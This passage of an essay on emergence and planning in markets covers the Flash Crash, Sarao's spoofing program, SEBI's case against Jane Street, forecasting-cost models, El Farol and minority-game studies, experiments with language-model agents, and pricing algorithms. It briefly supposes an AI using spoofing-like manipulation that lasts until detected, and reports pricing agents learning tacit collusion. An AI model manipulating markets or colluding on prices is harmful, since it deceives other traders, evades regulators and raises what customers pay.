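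In *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the fast traders using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded constantly but held few contracts for long, and they took part in about a third of all trading on the three days before the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

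To test whether the fast traders changed their behaviour during the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the traders' holdings moved with prices from second to second. They found no significant difference between the fall and the previous three days. So the fast traders followed their usual rule in unusual conditions, and the rule made the fall worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else.

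The fast traders were good at predicting prices, but only a moment ahead. In the days before the crash, they made 58 per cent of the purchases that used up the last contracts on offer before a price rise, compared with 34 per cent of all purchases of contracts on offer. Predicting the next second is valuable, but it is much less than modelling the whole market and one's own effect on it. The crash is therefore a fair example of an emergent outcome among rule-followers, even though many of the rules were sophisticated and written by clever people.

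People also made things worse. As prices fell, many firms' systems stopped trading automatically, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. So many firms withdrew that some orders to sell shares met only "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post when they don't want to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

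### Sarao's orders

Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from London. In 2015 the American authorities accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone could accept them. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), he asked a software company in 2009 to modify an ordinary trading platform so that it would cancel his orders whenever the market came close to them.

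The resulting program placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the current price. Everyone could see them because the exchange displays the total quantity on offer at each of the ten nearest prices. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, so almost none of them led to a trade. Many traders take a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall, and many automated systems look for such imbalances, so both sold in response to Sarao's orders. He sold before the price fell and bought at a lower price afterwards, then turned the program off and profited again as the price recovered.

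Sarao needed only a small price move to profit. On 4 May 2010, two days before the crash, he turned the program on 31 times. Over the day he bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823, or about $13.50 per contract. The smallest possible price change, called a tick, was worth $12.50 per contract, so even if all of his profit came from spoofing, he needed to gain only about one tick on each contract.

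Sarao's program worked only because other traders reacted to orders several ticks away from the current price. Like the blockbusting speculators who relied on frightened owners to sell, he supplied a false signal and relied on other people to act on it. The pattern persisted even as he exploited it, so a model of how traders respond to imbalances would have needed only a new source of imbalance.

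Trading programs have good reason to react to a surplus of sell orders, since a genuine surplus gives some information about where prices may go. A program that ignored the order book would be safe from spoofers but would lose this information. Spoofing can remain profitable as long as orders are genuine often enough for the order book to be worth reading.

### How much he contributed to the crash

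Sarao's program ran for most of the two and a half hours before the crash. From 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders, and by the end they were almost as large as all the buy orders combined. The CFTC argued that this helped create the conditions for the crash. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor, also concluded in a declaration for the CFTC that the program had contributed (described by Lofchie in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*).

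The timing complicates the case against Sarao. He cancelled the large orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. The CFTC said that on other days the price typically rebounded when he turned the program off, so a collapse at that point doesn't fit the usual pattern. His orders may still have driven away buyers earlier in the afternoon, and he placed some smaller spoof orders until 2:45.

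Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market, including those that never led to a trade. They found that order imbalances several ticks away from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. But they couldn't rule out that some programs had watched for the kind of imbalance he created, and that the imbalance had helped drive other traders out of the market.

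This finding is consistent with Sarao's profits, because someone who trades 65,000 contracts in a day can make money from a very small effect on prices. The price fell more than 200 ticks in the crash, so evidence that he could move it by a tick or so is weak evidence that he could have caused the rest of the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues compared the market that day to a system near a critical point, where a small disturbance can set off a movement of almost any size. If they are right, any one of millions of actions could have started the fall, and even if Sarao's did, no one, including him, could have foreseen it. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* similarly compares the market to nuclear power plants, whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene when something goes wrong.

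The courts didn't settle how much Navinder Sarao contributed to the crash. In November 2016, he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that he also accepted more than $38 million in penalties and repayments and admitted contributing to the imbalance on the day of the crash. This is narrower than admitting he caused the crash. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his "extraordinary cooperation" in catching other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported at the time that the size of his contribution was still in dispute.

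In both accounts, nobody intended the crash. Waddell & Reed wanted to reduce its risk and sold many of its contracts at very poor prices. The fast traders wanted to end the day holding almost nothing, and Sarao wanted small swings he could trade on. Sarao came closest to planning, because he chose his orders for their effect on everyone else, but his plan covered only the next few minutes and price moves of a few ticks.

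A blogger who reprinted the regulators' summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) wondered what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to disrupt the markets. The earlier sale of 75,000 contracts suggests that money alone might not be enough. The attacker would also have to recognize when buyers were scarce, and high trading volume on the day of the crash made the market look healthier than it was. An AI might recognize such moments better, but it would do so by studying feedback and falling liquidity, which are the usual subjects of emergence-based reasoning.

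### Changes to the rules

The authorities intervened rather than wait for traders to adapt. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers that halted trading in any S&P 500 share after a sudden large price move. Exchanges banned stub quotes later in 2010, and an explicit ban on spoofing took effect in July 2011. From 2013, the SEC replaced the circuit breakers with limits that prevent trades too far from a share's recent price.

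These rules changed the system but did not end sudden price swings. On 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening, the limits triggered nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds. Some traders complained that the halts made the funds harder to value. Kirilenko and colleagues also mention a sudden swing in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

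Sarao's advantage lasted much longer than the crash. The CFTC said that he used his program on at least 442 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015, and that he made about $40 million from trading E-minis in that period. His rivals could see the total quantity on offer at each price but not who had placed each order, so they could not easily recognize him. His advantage ended because investigators with access to the exchange's records took action against him. An AI that used a similar method might keep its advantage until someone could connect its actions to one another.

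### What happens when a trading strategy becomes public

Rivals can learn a strategy much faster once someone has published it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 company characteristics that researchers had found to predict share returns. One example is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for a time. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying shares with higher predicted returns and betting against those with lower ones.

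They compared three periods: the years covered by the original research, the gap between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication. The average return was 26 per cent lower in the gap than in the original data, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A strategy that originally earned 1 per cent a month would therefore earn 0.74 per cent in the gap and 0.42 per cent after publication.

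Some of this decline would happen even without rivals, because researchers who test many possible predictors will find some that worked only by chance, and these will fail in new data. The first 26 points came before publication, when investors could hardly have learned from the papers, so McLean and Pontiff treated them as the most that chance findings could explain. They attributed the other 32 points to investors who had read the research. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication, as expected if investors were acting on the findings.

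The returns didn't fall to zero, and they held up better for shares that are expensive or risky to trade. Co-adaptation removes an advantage only to the extent that traders can profit from removing it. The effect may also not be general. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020) examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere may have read the same papers but found the strategies harder to carry out, or the American decline may have other causes.

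These results support an intermediate position on the argument from planning. A regularity that depends on other people's mistakes weakens once enough people understand it, which is the weak version of the argument. But no single planner captures the whole gain for long, because each investor who trades on the pattern pushes prices in the direction that removes it.

### The Indian case against Jane Street

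A large enough trader can try to move a price in one market to profit in another. In July 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of doing this with an index of bank shares. According to SEBI's interim order, Jane Street bought large quantities of the shares and related futures in the morning, which pushed up the index, while it built a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later in the day.

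SEBI said that on 17 January 2024 Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on shares and futures and gained about 7.3 billion on options. Moving the market costs most large investors money, because their buying raises the price they have to pay. According to SEBI, Jane Street took the losses on shares and futures in order to move the market.

SEBI temporarily barred the firm from the market and ordered it to set aside about 48 billion rupees, or $570 million, in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and said its trades were ordinary arbitrage, which profits from a gap between two prices that should match and helps to close that gap. It paid the money into an escrow account, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month. In September 2025, Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, saying that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its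 defence.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart from trades alone, because an arbitrageur also buys in one market and sells in another. The relative sizes of the two positions matter, since an arbitrageur would normally keep them roughly equal. The reason the prices differed also matters.

An earlier lawsuit shows why firms keep their strategies secret. In 2024, Jane Street sued two former traders and the hedge fund that had hired them, alleging that they had taken a valuable strategy for trading Indian options. Jane Street told the court that its profits from the strategy fell sharply after the fund began trading. The parties later settled. The lawsuit also drew attention to how much Jane Street was earning in India, which may have helped prompt the regulator to act.

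### When good predictions cost money

In the cases so far, some traders understood the market better than others. In *A Rational Route to Randomness*, William Brock and Cars Hommes (1997) asked what would happen if anyone could buy an accurate forecast. They modeled a crop market in which farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price.

Suppose the average farmer grows two more tonnes for every £1 by which the expected price rises, and buyers want one tonne less for every £1 by which the actual price rises. Farmers can use last season's price as a free forecast. If that price was 10p above normal, they grow 0.2 tonnes too much, and the price has to fall to 20p below normal before buyers take it all. Next season the farmers grow too little, and the price rises to 40p above normal. If every farmer uses the free forecast, each swing is twice as large as the one before.

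Farmers can instead pay £1 for a forecast that is exactly right. It has to take account of the other farmers too, including those who still rely on last season's price. If p is the difference from the normal price and n is the share of farmers who pay, then

pₜ = −2 · (n · pₜ + (1 − n) · pₜ₋₁)

which gives

pₜ = −[2(1 − n)/(1 + 2n)] · pₜ₋₁

The difference doubles and changes sign each season when nobody pays, and halves each season when half the farmers pay. Prices settle only if more than a quarter of farmers pay.

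Whether a farmer should pay for a forecast depends on how much money a bad one would lose them. A farmer who expects a price £1 too high grows two unwanted tonnes and loses an average of 50p on each, or £1 in total. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, so the loss in pounds is the square of the error. Suppose that half the farmers buy the forecast if the free one would have lost them more than £1 last season, and that none do otherwise.

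| Season | Share of farmers who pay | Difference from normal price | Loss from using the free forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −£0.20 | £0.09 |
| 2 | None | +£0.40 | £0.36 |
| 3 | None | −£0.80 | £1.44 |
| 4 | Half | +£0.40 | £1.44 |
| 5 | Half | −£0.20 | £0.36 |
| 6 | None | +£0.40 | £0.36 |
| 7 | None | −£0.80 | £1.44 |

The free forecast works well at first, so nobody pays for the accurate one, and the swings grow until being wrong costs too much. Half the farmers then buy the accurate forecast, which calms the market. That makes the accurate forecast worth less than £1, so they stop buying it and the swings return. From the third season on, the pattern repeats every four seasons.

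In Brock and Hommes's own model, farmers switch more gradually. The share who pay for the accurate forecast is 1/(1 + e^(−βA)), where A is how much better that forecast did than the free one last season, minus its cost, and β measures how readily farmers switch. At the normal price, both forecasts are right, so A equals minus the cost. In the example, more than a quarter of farmers then pay only if β times the cost is below about 1.1. Above that, the normal price is unstable. If β is high enough, prices become chaotic, even with no outside shocks and every farmer choosing sensibly between the two forecasts.

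The resulting price cycle is emergent, even though farmers can always buy an accurate forecast. No farmer wants the swings, but each would prefer that somebody else pay to prevent them. The farmers who buy the forecast understand the whole market but are each too small to affect it, so they aren't planners in the full sense. A farmer who owned half the land would have a reason to pay every season, because they would benefit directly from calmer prices.

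Cheaper forecasts would reduce the problem. If the accurate forecast cost 1p instead of £1, the swings in the table would be a tenth as large, and in the gradual version a low enough cost would make prices stable. An AI that made good forecasts nearly free could calm a market like this one. This would be harder in real markets, because a trader who wants a perfect forecast must predict other traders who are also trying to predict him.

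Buyers may have disappeared in the Flash Crash because, as with the accurate forecast, nobody wants to pay to stay ready while the market is calm. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang (2008) in which staying ready to trade at all times is costly, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden wave of selling. Prices can then crash without any bad news.

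### Arthur's proposal to look for exploits in advance

W. Brian Arthur, one of the founders of complexity economics, treats exploitation of systems as a normal part of his subject. In *All Systems Will Be Gamed* (2014), he argues that people will find a way to exploit almost any economic or social system, and that economists can often foresee how. He describes four common methods: using information that others lack, adjusting behaviour to suit the measures used to judge it, taking control of part of a system, and using a system's rules in ways its designers never intended.

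The market cases fit these categories fairly well. Sarao used the right to cancel orders, which honest traders need, for a purpose the exchange didn't intend. SEBI alleges that Jane Street briefly took control of one part of the market to profit in another. In both cases, someone who knew that traders react to order imbalances, or that option payments depend on an index, might have guessed the method beforehand.

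Arthur compares economics unfavourably with engineering, where people routinely study how structures and aircraft fail and use what they learn to test new designs. He proposes that economists do the same with policies by simulating the people affected and looking for places where someone would gain by behaving differently. They could then add that behaviour to the simulation and see what fails. A more ambitious simulation might let the agents discover new exploits themselves, much as the trained adversary discovered how to beat KataGo.

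This proposal makes premise 1 of the argument from planning harder to defend, since a leading complexity economist allows for planners and wants to search for their plans. It is also the kind of new derivation that the weak version calls for. But a simulation can reveal only exploits that its rules allow, and a capable planner may find one that depends on something the modeller left out.

Markets are especially hard to simulate in enough detail. The Go researchers could query a copy of KataGo, but analysts of the Flash Crash, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, had no access to the specifications of the trading programs running that day. They also couldn't repeat the afternoon to see what would have happened without Sarao.

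## The El Farol bar and the minority game: everyone predicts the crowd

Traders try to predict prices that depend on other traders' predictions, but they differ so much in wealth, speed and information that it is hard to isolate the effect of this circularity. W. Brian Arthur did so in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) with a problem about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. He imagined 100 people who decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people come. They have to predict attendance from past weeks' numbers alone, and they go if they expect fewer than 60 people and stay home otherwise.

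A forecast that everyone shares is bound to be wrong. If all 100 people expect a crowd of 30, they all go, and if they all expect 90, nobody does. In the inflation example, though, a shared forecast could come true. Game theorists usually assume that players will reach an equilibrium, since otherwise somebody could gain by acting differently. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets doubts that people facing Arthur's problem would reach one, even if they tried again every Thursday. If attendance does reach a steady state, she argues, people must keep behaving differently from one another.

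### Arthur's simulation

Arthur simulated people who learn by trial and error. Suppose attendance in the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. One person might predict last week's figure, 35, and another the figure from two weeks ago, 22, so both would go. Someone who reflects last week's figure around 50 would predict 65, and someone who expects a five-week cycle would predict 76, so these two would stay home. Arthur wrote several dozen predictors of this kind and gave each person a random selection of, say, 6, 12 or 23. Each week people used whichever of their own predictors was the most accurate so far, then checked all of them against the new attendance.

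Average attendance always settled at 60. On average, 40 per cent of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 and the rest forecast fewer, without anyone arranging it. Suppose 70 per cent of people were using predictors that forecast a crowd. Only 30 would go, so predictors with forecasts near 30 would start to look accurate and people would switch to them. Cycles disappeared for a similar reason, because people who noticed that every third week was busy stayed at home that week. The predictors in use never stopped changing, and Arthur compared them to the trees in a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go.

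The result requires some variety among the predictors, but they don't have to be carefully chosen. If every predictor forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

Arthur's agents have internal models, in Holland's sense, of the group's total attendance. They are not quite planners, because each treats attendance as a fact about the world and overlooks their own contribution to it. The average attendance of 60 is emergent, since each agent wants a pleasant evening and has no reason to care about the average.

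### Predictors that evolve

Arthur expected the objection that he had given people fixed and clumsy predictors. He wrote that he "would be surprised" if more intelligent ones changed the results in any important way. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline tested this in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* (1999). Each of their 100 agents had ten predictors, each a weighted sum of attendance in up to ten past weeks. Before every decision, the agent made a randomly altered copy of each predictor and kept the ten of the twenty that best fitted the last 12 weeks. It repeated this ten times, then used the best predictor.

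Over 300 simulations of 982 weeks each, attendance averaged 56.3 once the early swings had died down, a small but statistically clear difference from 60. By trying to predict one another, the agents made attendance far more erratic than random choices would have. Its standard deviation was 17.6 in a typical run, compared with 4.9 (√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4)) if everyone had ignored the past and gone with a probability of 0.6.

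Fogel and colleagues described the result as chaos, but their statistical tests found no significant evidence of chaos, cycles or trends. They could describe the swings quite well with a table that gave the chance of moving from each attendance figure one week to every figure the next. The long-run distribution they calculated from this table matched 300 fresh simulations. A different regularity had therefore replaced the steady average, as we would expect from the weak version of the argument from planning. But greater intelligence may not have been the cause. Fogel and colleagues allowed only weighted sums, whereas Arthur used several kinds of rule and didn't list them all. Attendance might swing more widely in a population limited to one kind of rule, whether or not its rules evolve.

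### The minority game

El Farol is hard to analyse mathematically, so physicists turned to a simpler related model, the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in the 1990s. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina solved a version of it in their 1999 paper *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*.

In the minority game, an odd number N of agents each choose +1 or −1, which might stand for buying and selling, and those on the less popular side win. A is the sum of all the choices, and an agent who chooses a receives −aA points. If 60 agents choose +1 and 41 choose −1, A is 19, so each of the 60 loses 19 points and each of the 41 gains 19. All the agents together lose A² points, here 361. The average of A² over many rounds, written σ², measures how badly the agents coordinate. If 101 agents choose by tossing coins, σ² is 101 and the typical imbalance is about 10,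 compared with 1 for the best possible split, 51 to 50.

The agents also see some public information, such as which side won each of the last five rounds. Five rounds can turn out in 32 ways, so there are 32 possible information states, and a strategy is a table that gives a choice for each state. Every agent has a few randomly drawn strategies and scores each one, used or not, by how well it seems to have performed. The higher a strategy's score, the more likely the agent is to use it next, much as the farmers in the crop market switched between forecasts. In the version that Marsili and colleagues solved, the state is random in each round. The agents' collective behaviour then depends on α, the number of states divided by the number of agents. With 32 states and 101 agents, α is about 0.32.

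### Why one agent's own impact matters

To score a strategy she didn't use, an agent has to work out what would have happened if she had used it. Suppose the split was 51 to 50 and she was one of the 51, so she lost a point. She might conclude that joining the other side would have earned her a point, since that side won. But if she had switched, that side would have had 51 members and she would still have lost a point. She overrated the other choice by 2 points because she ignored how her own move would change the split.

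An unused strategy recommends what she did anyway about half the time, so she overrates unused strategies by an average of 1 point a round. She can correct for this by adding a bonus, η, to the score of the strategy she used. With η at 0 she ignores her own impact, and with η at 1 she accounts for it about correctly.

Economists often ignore each agent's own impact on prices and assume that buyers and sellers take prices as given. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, explain that this is usually justified on the grounds that one agent's share of total demand is negligible when there are many agents. In the minority game, however, Marsili and colleagues found that taking agents' own impact into account makes a large difference even in a very large population.

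| | Agents ignore own impact (η = 0) | Agents allow for it (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| What learning reduces | Predictable imbalances | All imbalances |
| Stable states | One, or a connected range of them when there are many agents | Exponentially many, at or near Nash equilibria |
| Effect of adding agents | Coordination improves up to a critical number, then gets worse | Coordination keeps improving |
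| What an agent ends up doing | Often alternates between strategies | Keeps to one strategy |

Agents who ignore their own impact are good at removing predictable patterns. If +1 usually loses in a certain state, some of them shift to strategies that choose −1 there, until neither choice is better on average. When each agent has two strategies, they remove every such pattern once α falls below about 0.34, which for 32 states means about 95 agents or more. But agents can still lose many points in a game that is unpredictable in this sense. Suppose A alternates between 30 and −30 each time a certain state comes up. Neither choice is better on average, yet the agents together lose 900 points every time.

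Large populations of agents that react strongly to their strategies' scores behave rather like this. The agents keep overrating the strategies they aren't using, switch to them at about the same time, and tend to do the opposite of what they did when the same state last came up. Marsili and colleagues admitted that such agents may be unrealistic, with rationality "bounded below the level of common sense". Each agent notices that a strategy does well until she adopts it and badly afterwards, but she never works out why.

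When there are many agents and few states, even a tiny bonus improves coordination sharply. Marsili and colleagues tried the equivalent of 101 agents with eight states, well past the critical point, and σ² dropped abruptly as η rose above zero. They reported that the drop can be several orders of magnitude in populations prone to mass switching. With 64 states, the improvement was gradual. At η = 0, a large population can drift among many arrangements that are equally free of patterns. The bonus favours those in which each agent keeps to a single strategy, which have much smaller imbalances. The solution for η = 0 is exact for very large populations, but the results for higher values rest partly on approximations and simulations.

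An agent has a selfish reason to use the bonus, because for any fixed behaviour by the others, her average payoff rises or stays the same as her own η increases towards 1. She doesn't have to deduce the equilibrium, since agents at η = 1 still learn from experience and reach arrangements that would take an enormous calculation to find by reasoning. The decisive difference is whether agents allow for their own effect on the aggregate, which is part of what makes an agent a planner. This is good evidence for the weak version of the argument, although here planning improves the collective result.

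### Nobody chooses the equilibrium

With 101 agents and a single information state, every 51–50 split is a Nash equilibrium, and there are about 4 × 10²⁹ of them. All are equally good for the group, but each agent would prefer to be in the minority of 50. Marsili and colleagues found that the agents' initial beliefs about their strategies determine which equilibrium they reach. Even perfect reasoners would have to guess which equilibrium the others expected.

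*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version of El Farol whose payoffs show how much can depend on which equilibrium is selected. Going to the bar earns 10 points if it is less than 70 per cent full and loses 2 points otherwise, while staying at home earns 1. If 69 people out of 100 always go and 31 never do, nobody gains by changing, and the average payoff is 7.2. But the 31 may see no reason why they should be the ones to stay at home. If everyone instead goes with the same probability, then in equilibrium going is worth the same on average as staying at home. The bar is then too full three-quarters of the times that any given person goes (10 × ¼ − 2 × ¾ = 1). Everyone averages 1 point, the same as if they all stayed at home, even though nobody has made a mistake.

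Marsili and colleagues point out that if two agents in the minority game could communicate, they would both benefit from agreeing to toss a coin and always take opposite sides. A planner in charge of many agents could do the same on a larger scale. If it controlled 50 of the 101 and the other 51 tossed coins, its best plan would be to send 25 each way. The coin-tossers would still determine which side won, but the planner would break even instead of losing 50 points a round on average, and the typical imbalance would fall from about 10 to about 7.

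A newcomer could profit in a population below the critical number, where some patterns remain to exploit. If the imbalance A averages 5 in a certain state, someone who joins the other side gains 4 points on average, because her choice reduces the imbalance by 1. As more agents join and learn, they remove the patterns that gave the newcomer her advantage.

### Whether more capable players settle down

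Giving minority-game agents more strategies makes them more capable, at least individually, because each can consider more ways to exploit any patterns that remain. But when agents who ignore their own impact all gain strategies, they pass the critical point, and further strategies push σ² back up towards the coin-tossing level. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people pursuing their own interests ruin a shared resource. Agents who allow for their own impact instead coordinate better as they get more strategies.

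Players who keep adapting to each other may also never settle. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (Fellman, 2007) discusses a 2002 study by Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer, in which two players of rock-paper-scissors gradually adjust how often they make each move. If one plays rock too often, the other shifts towards paper, which gives the first a reason to shift towards scissors, and so on. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, their play never approaches the equilibrium, in which both make each move a third of the time. It can follow a simple path or a chaotic one, depending on the frequencies they start with. In the study's other versions of the game, the chaos was only temporary.

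More complicated games may make this worse. In 2013, Tobias Galla and Farmer studied randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves. Depending on the game and how the players learned, play settled on a unique outcome or one of a huge number of possible outcomes, or it remained chaotic. Some of the chaos was so complicated that play was effectively random. In 2019, Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Farmer looked for cycles in which each move is the best reply to the one before, as in rock-paper-scissors. These cycles predicted when six well-known ways of learning would fail to converge, and they were especially common in games that were both complicated and competitive.

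These findings concern players who learn as they go. A planner that could calculate an equilibrium beforehand might just play it, which is safe in a two-player zero-sum game. But with more players or partly shared interests, an equilibrium strategy may do badly unless the others play the same equilibrium. The planner then has to predict how the others will learn, which it can't do for long if their learning is chaotic.

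### Language models in the same position

Researchers have recently replaced the simulated bar-goers with language models, which can reason about other people in words. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents could also talk to one another. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that these 20 agents formed social groups and that attendance fluctuated slightly above the limit.

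In Mori and Johnson's experiments, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. They couldn't communicate, but they knew the limit and saw recent attendance. With four agents and two places, deciding by coin toss would overload the resource in 31 per cent of rounds. Smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 54 per cent, and larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models find the same patterns in the same history and so make the same choice.

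They also warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities written into the agents' instructions. Personality had a large effect: when three large models competed for one place, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds and optimists in 89 per cent. Even agents instructed to do the opposite of most people overloaded it in 70 per cent. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, set out to vary such factors one at a time, including the mix of models and the agents' ability to learn.

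An overload in Mori and Johnson's game also isn't necessarily a mistake. Agents gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. If three of the four went, all three lost a point, but any one of them would also have lost a point by staying away, because there would then have been room. Three agents going is thus a Nash equilibrium, as is two going, though the group scores lower with three. If no more than three agents ever went, and exactly two went whenever there was no overload, the larger models lost a combined average of 1.45 points a round, compared with 1.5 for agents tossing coins. The overload rate alone therefore doesn't show that the larger models played badly under these scoring rules.

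### When every driver expects the others to switch

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found clearer mistakes in a game with two identical roads. Travel time on each road is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey. In the main experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose a road every day. Each knew which road it had taken and how long the journey took on each of the past five days, and was instructed to consider how others might react to the same information.

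| Daily message to all 50 agents | What they did | Typical average journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | Swung between the roads less violently | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | Stayed near an even split | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would probably follow it | About 96 per cent crowded onto the other road and stayed there | 95 minutes |

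With no message, the agents behaved much like the large minority-game populations that ignore their own impact. Coin-tossing would have given an average of 60.8 minutes.

The warning produced a lasting imbalance that the minority game doesn't. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have cut the journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. This is far from a Nash equilibrium, yet it persisted for all 100 days of the longest runs. The agents mostly explained their choices by saying that others would switch, though such explanations may not reflect how a model decides. If they do, each agent expected the others to take the warning at face value, but the others were copies of it that received the same warning and second-guessed it in the same way.

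More reasoning helped in one model but not in another. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, the average journey under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes, compared with about 92 in matching runs without reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and journeys took about 92 minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted away from the recommended road when warned, but journeys lengthened by only 3 to 5 minutes.

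People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20. Every group stayed near an even split, and journeys took about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which probably helped balance the roads. Kets thought a steady state would need this kind of lasting variety.

In groups that mixed people with copies of GPT-5.4 mini, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With five people and 15 agents, people took that road 91 per cent of the time, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. People didn't need an accurate picture of the group to do this. When only a quarter of the drivers were AI agents, people guessed on average that 63 per cent were. They could have learned just by keeping to a road that had been fast. Their advantage lasted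 because the agents kept avoiding the emptier road.

Whoever writes the messages influences the agents more than any driver does. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the travel times with the tip and warning halfway through a run, no agent took the less crowded road the next day. Sending different messages to different agents could also improve the result. In groups of 20 agents, journeys averaged 71 minutes when all of them received the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the tip and warning. The average was 65 minutes when five received the warning and the other 15 received the travel times. A planner who controlled the messages could therefore nearly choose the outcome, at least while the drivers were almost identical.

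## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

The AI drivers in the road experiment all lost time when they second-guessed one another, but sellers who anticipate one another can all gain, because their customers pay the higher prices. When researchers have told AI agents only to maximize profit for the one seller each represents, the agents have often ended up charging well above the competitive price. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement.

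### Competitive and monopoly prices

Two of the best-known experiments use essentially the same market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If one seller charges p and the other charges r, the first sells this many units per period:

100 · e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
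|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The competitive price is 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium if the sellers compete only once. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Two separate sellers would both like to keep their prices at 1.92, but each could earn more for a while by cutting its own price to 1.66.

Retaliation can remove this temptation. If the second seller responds to the cut by charging 1.47, the first can do no better than charge 1.47 too. One period at that price costs it 11.4, more than the 7.3 it gained from the cut. If the retaliation lasts forever, a seller does better to keep its price high if it values each period's profit at more than about 39 per cent of the previous period's. Retaliation also requires the sellers to notice each other's price cuts. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma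 again, with a range of prices instead of two moves.

### Simple learning programs and German petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first well-known demonstration that pricing agents can keep prices high without an agreement. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation and corrects its estimates by trial and error. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result also held with more sellers, with sellers whose costs differed, and with uncertain demand.

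These programs follow learned rules for responding to recent prices and have no model of the market, so tacit collusion doesn't require planning. But they need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

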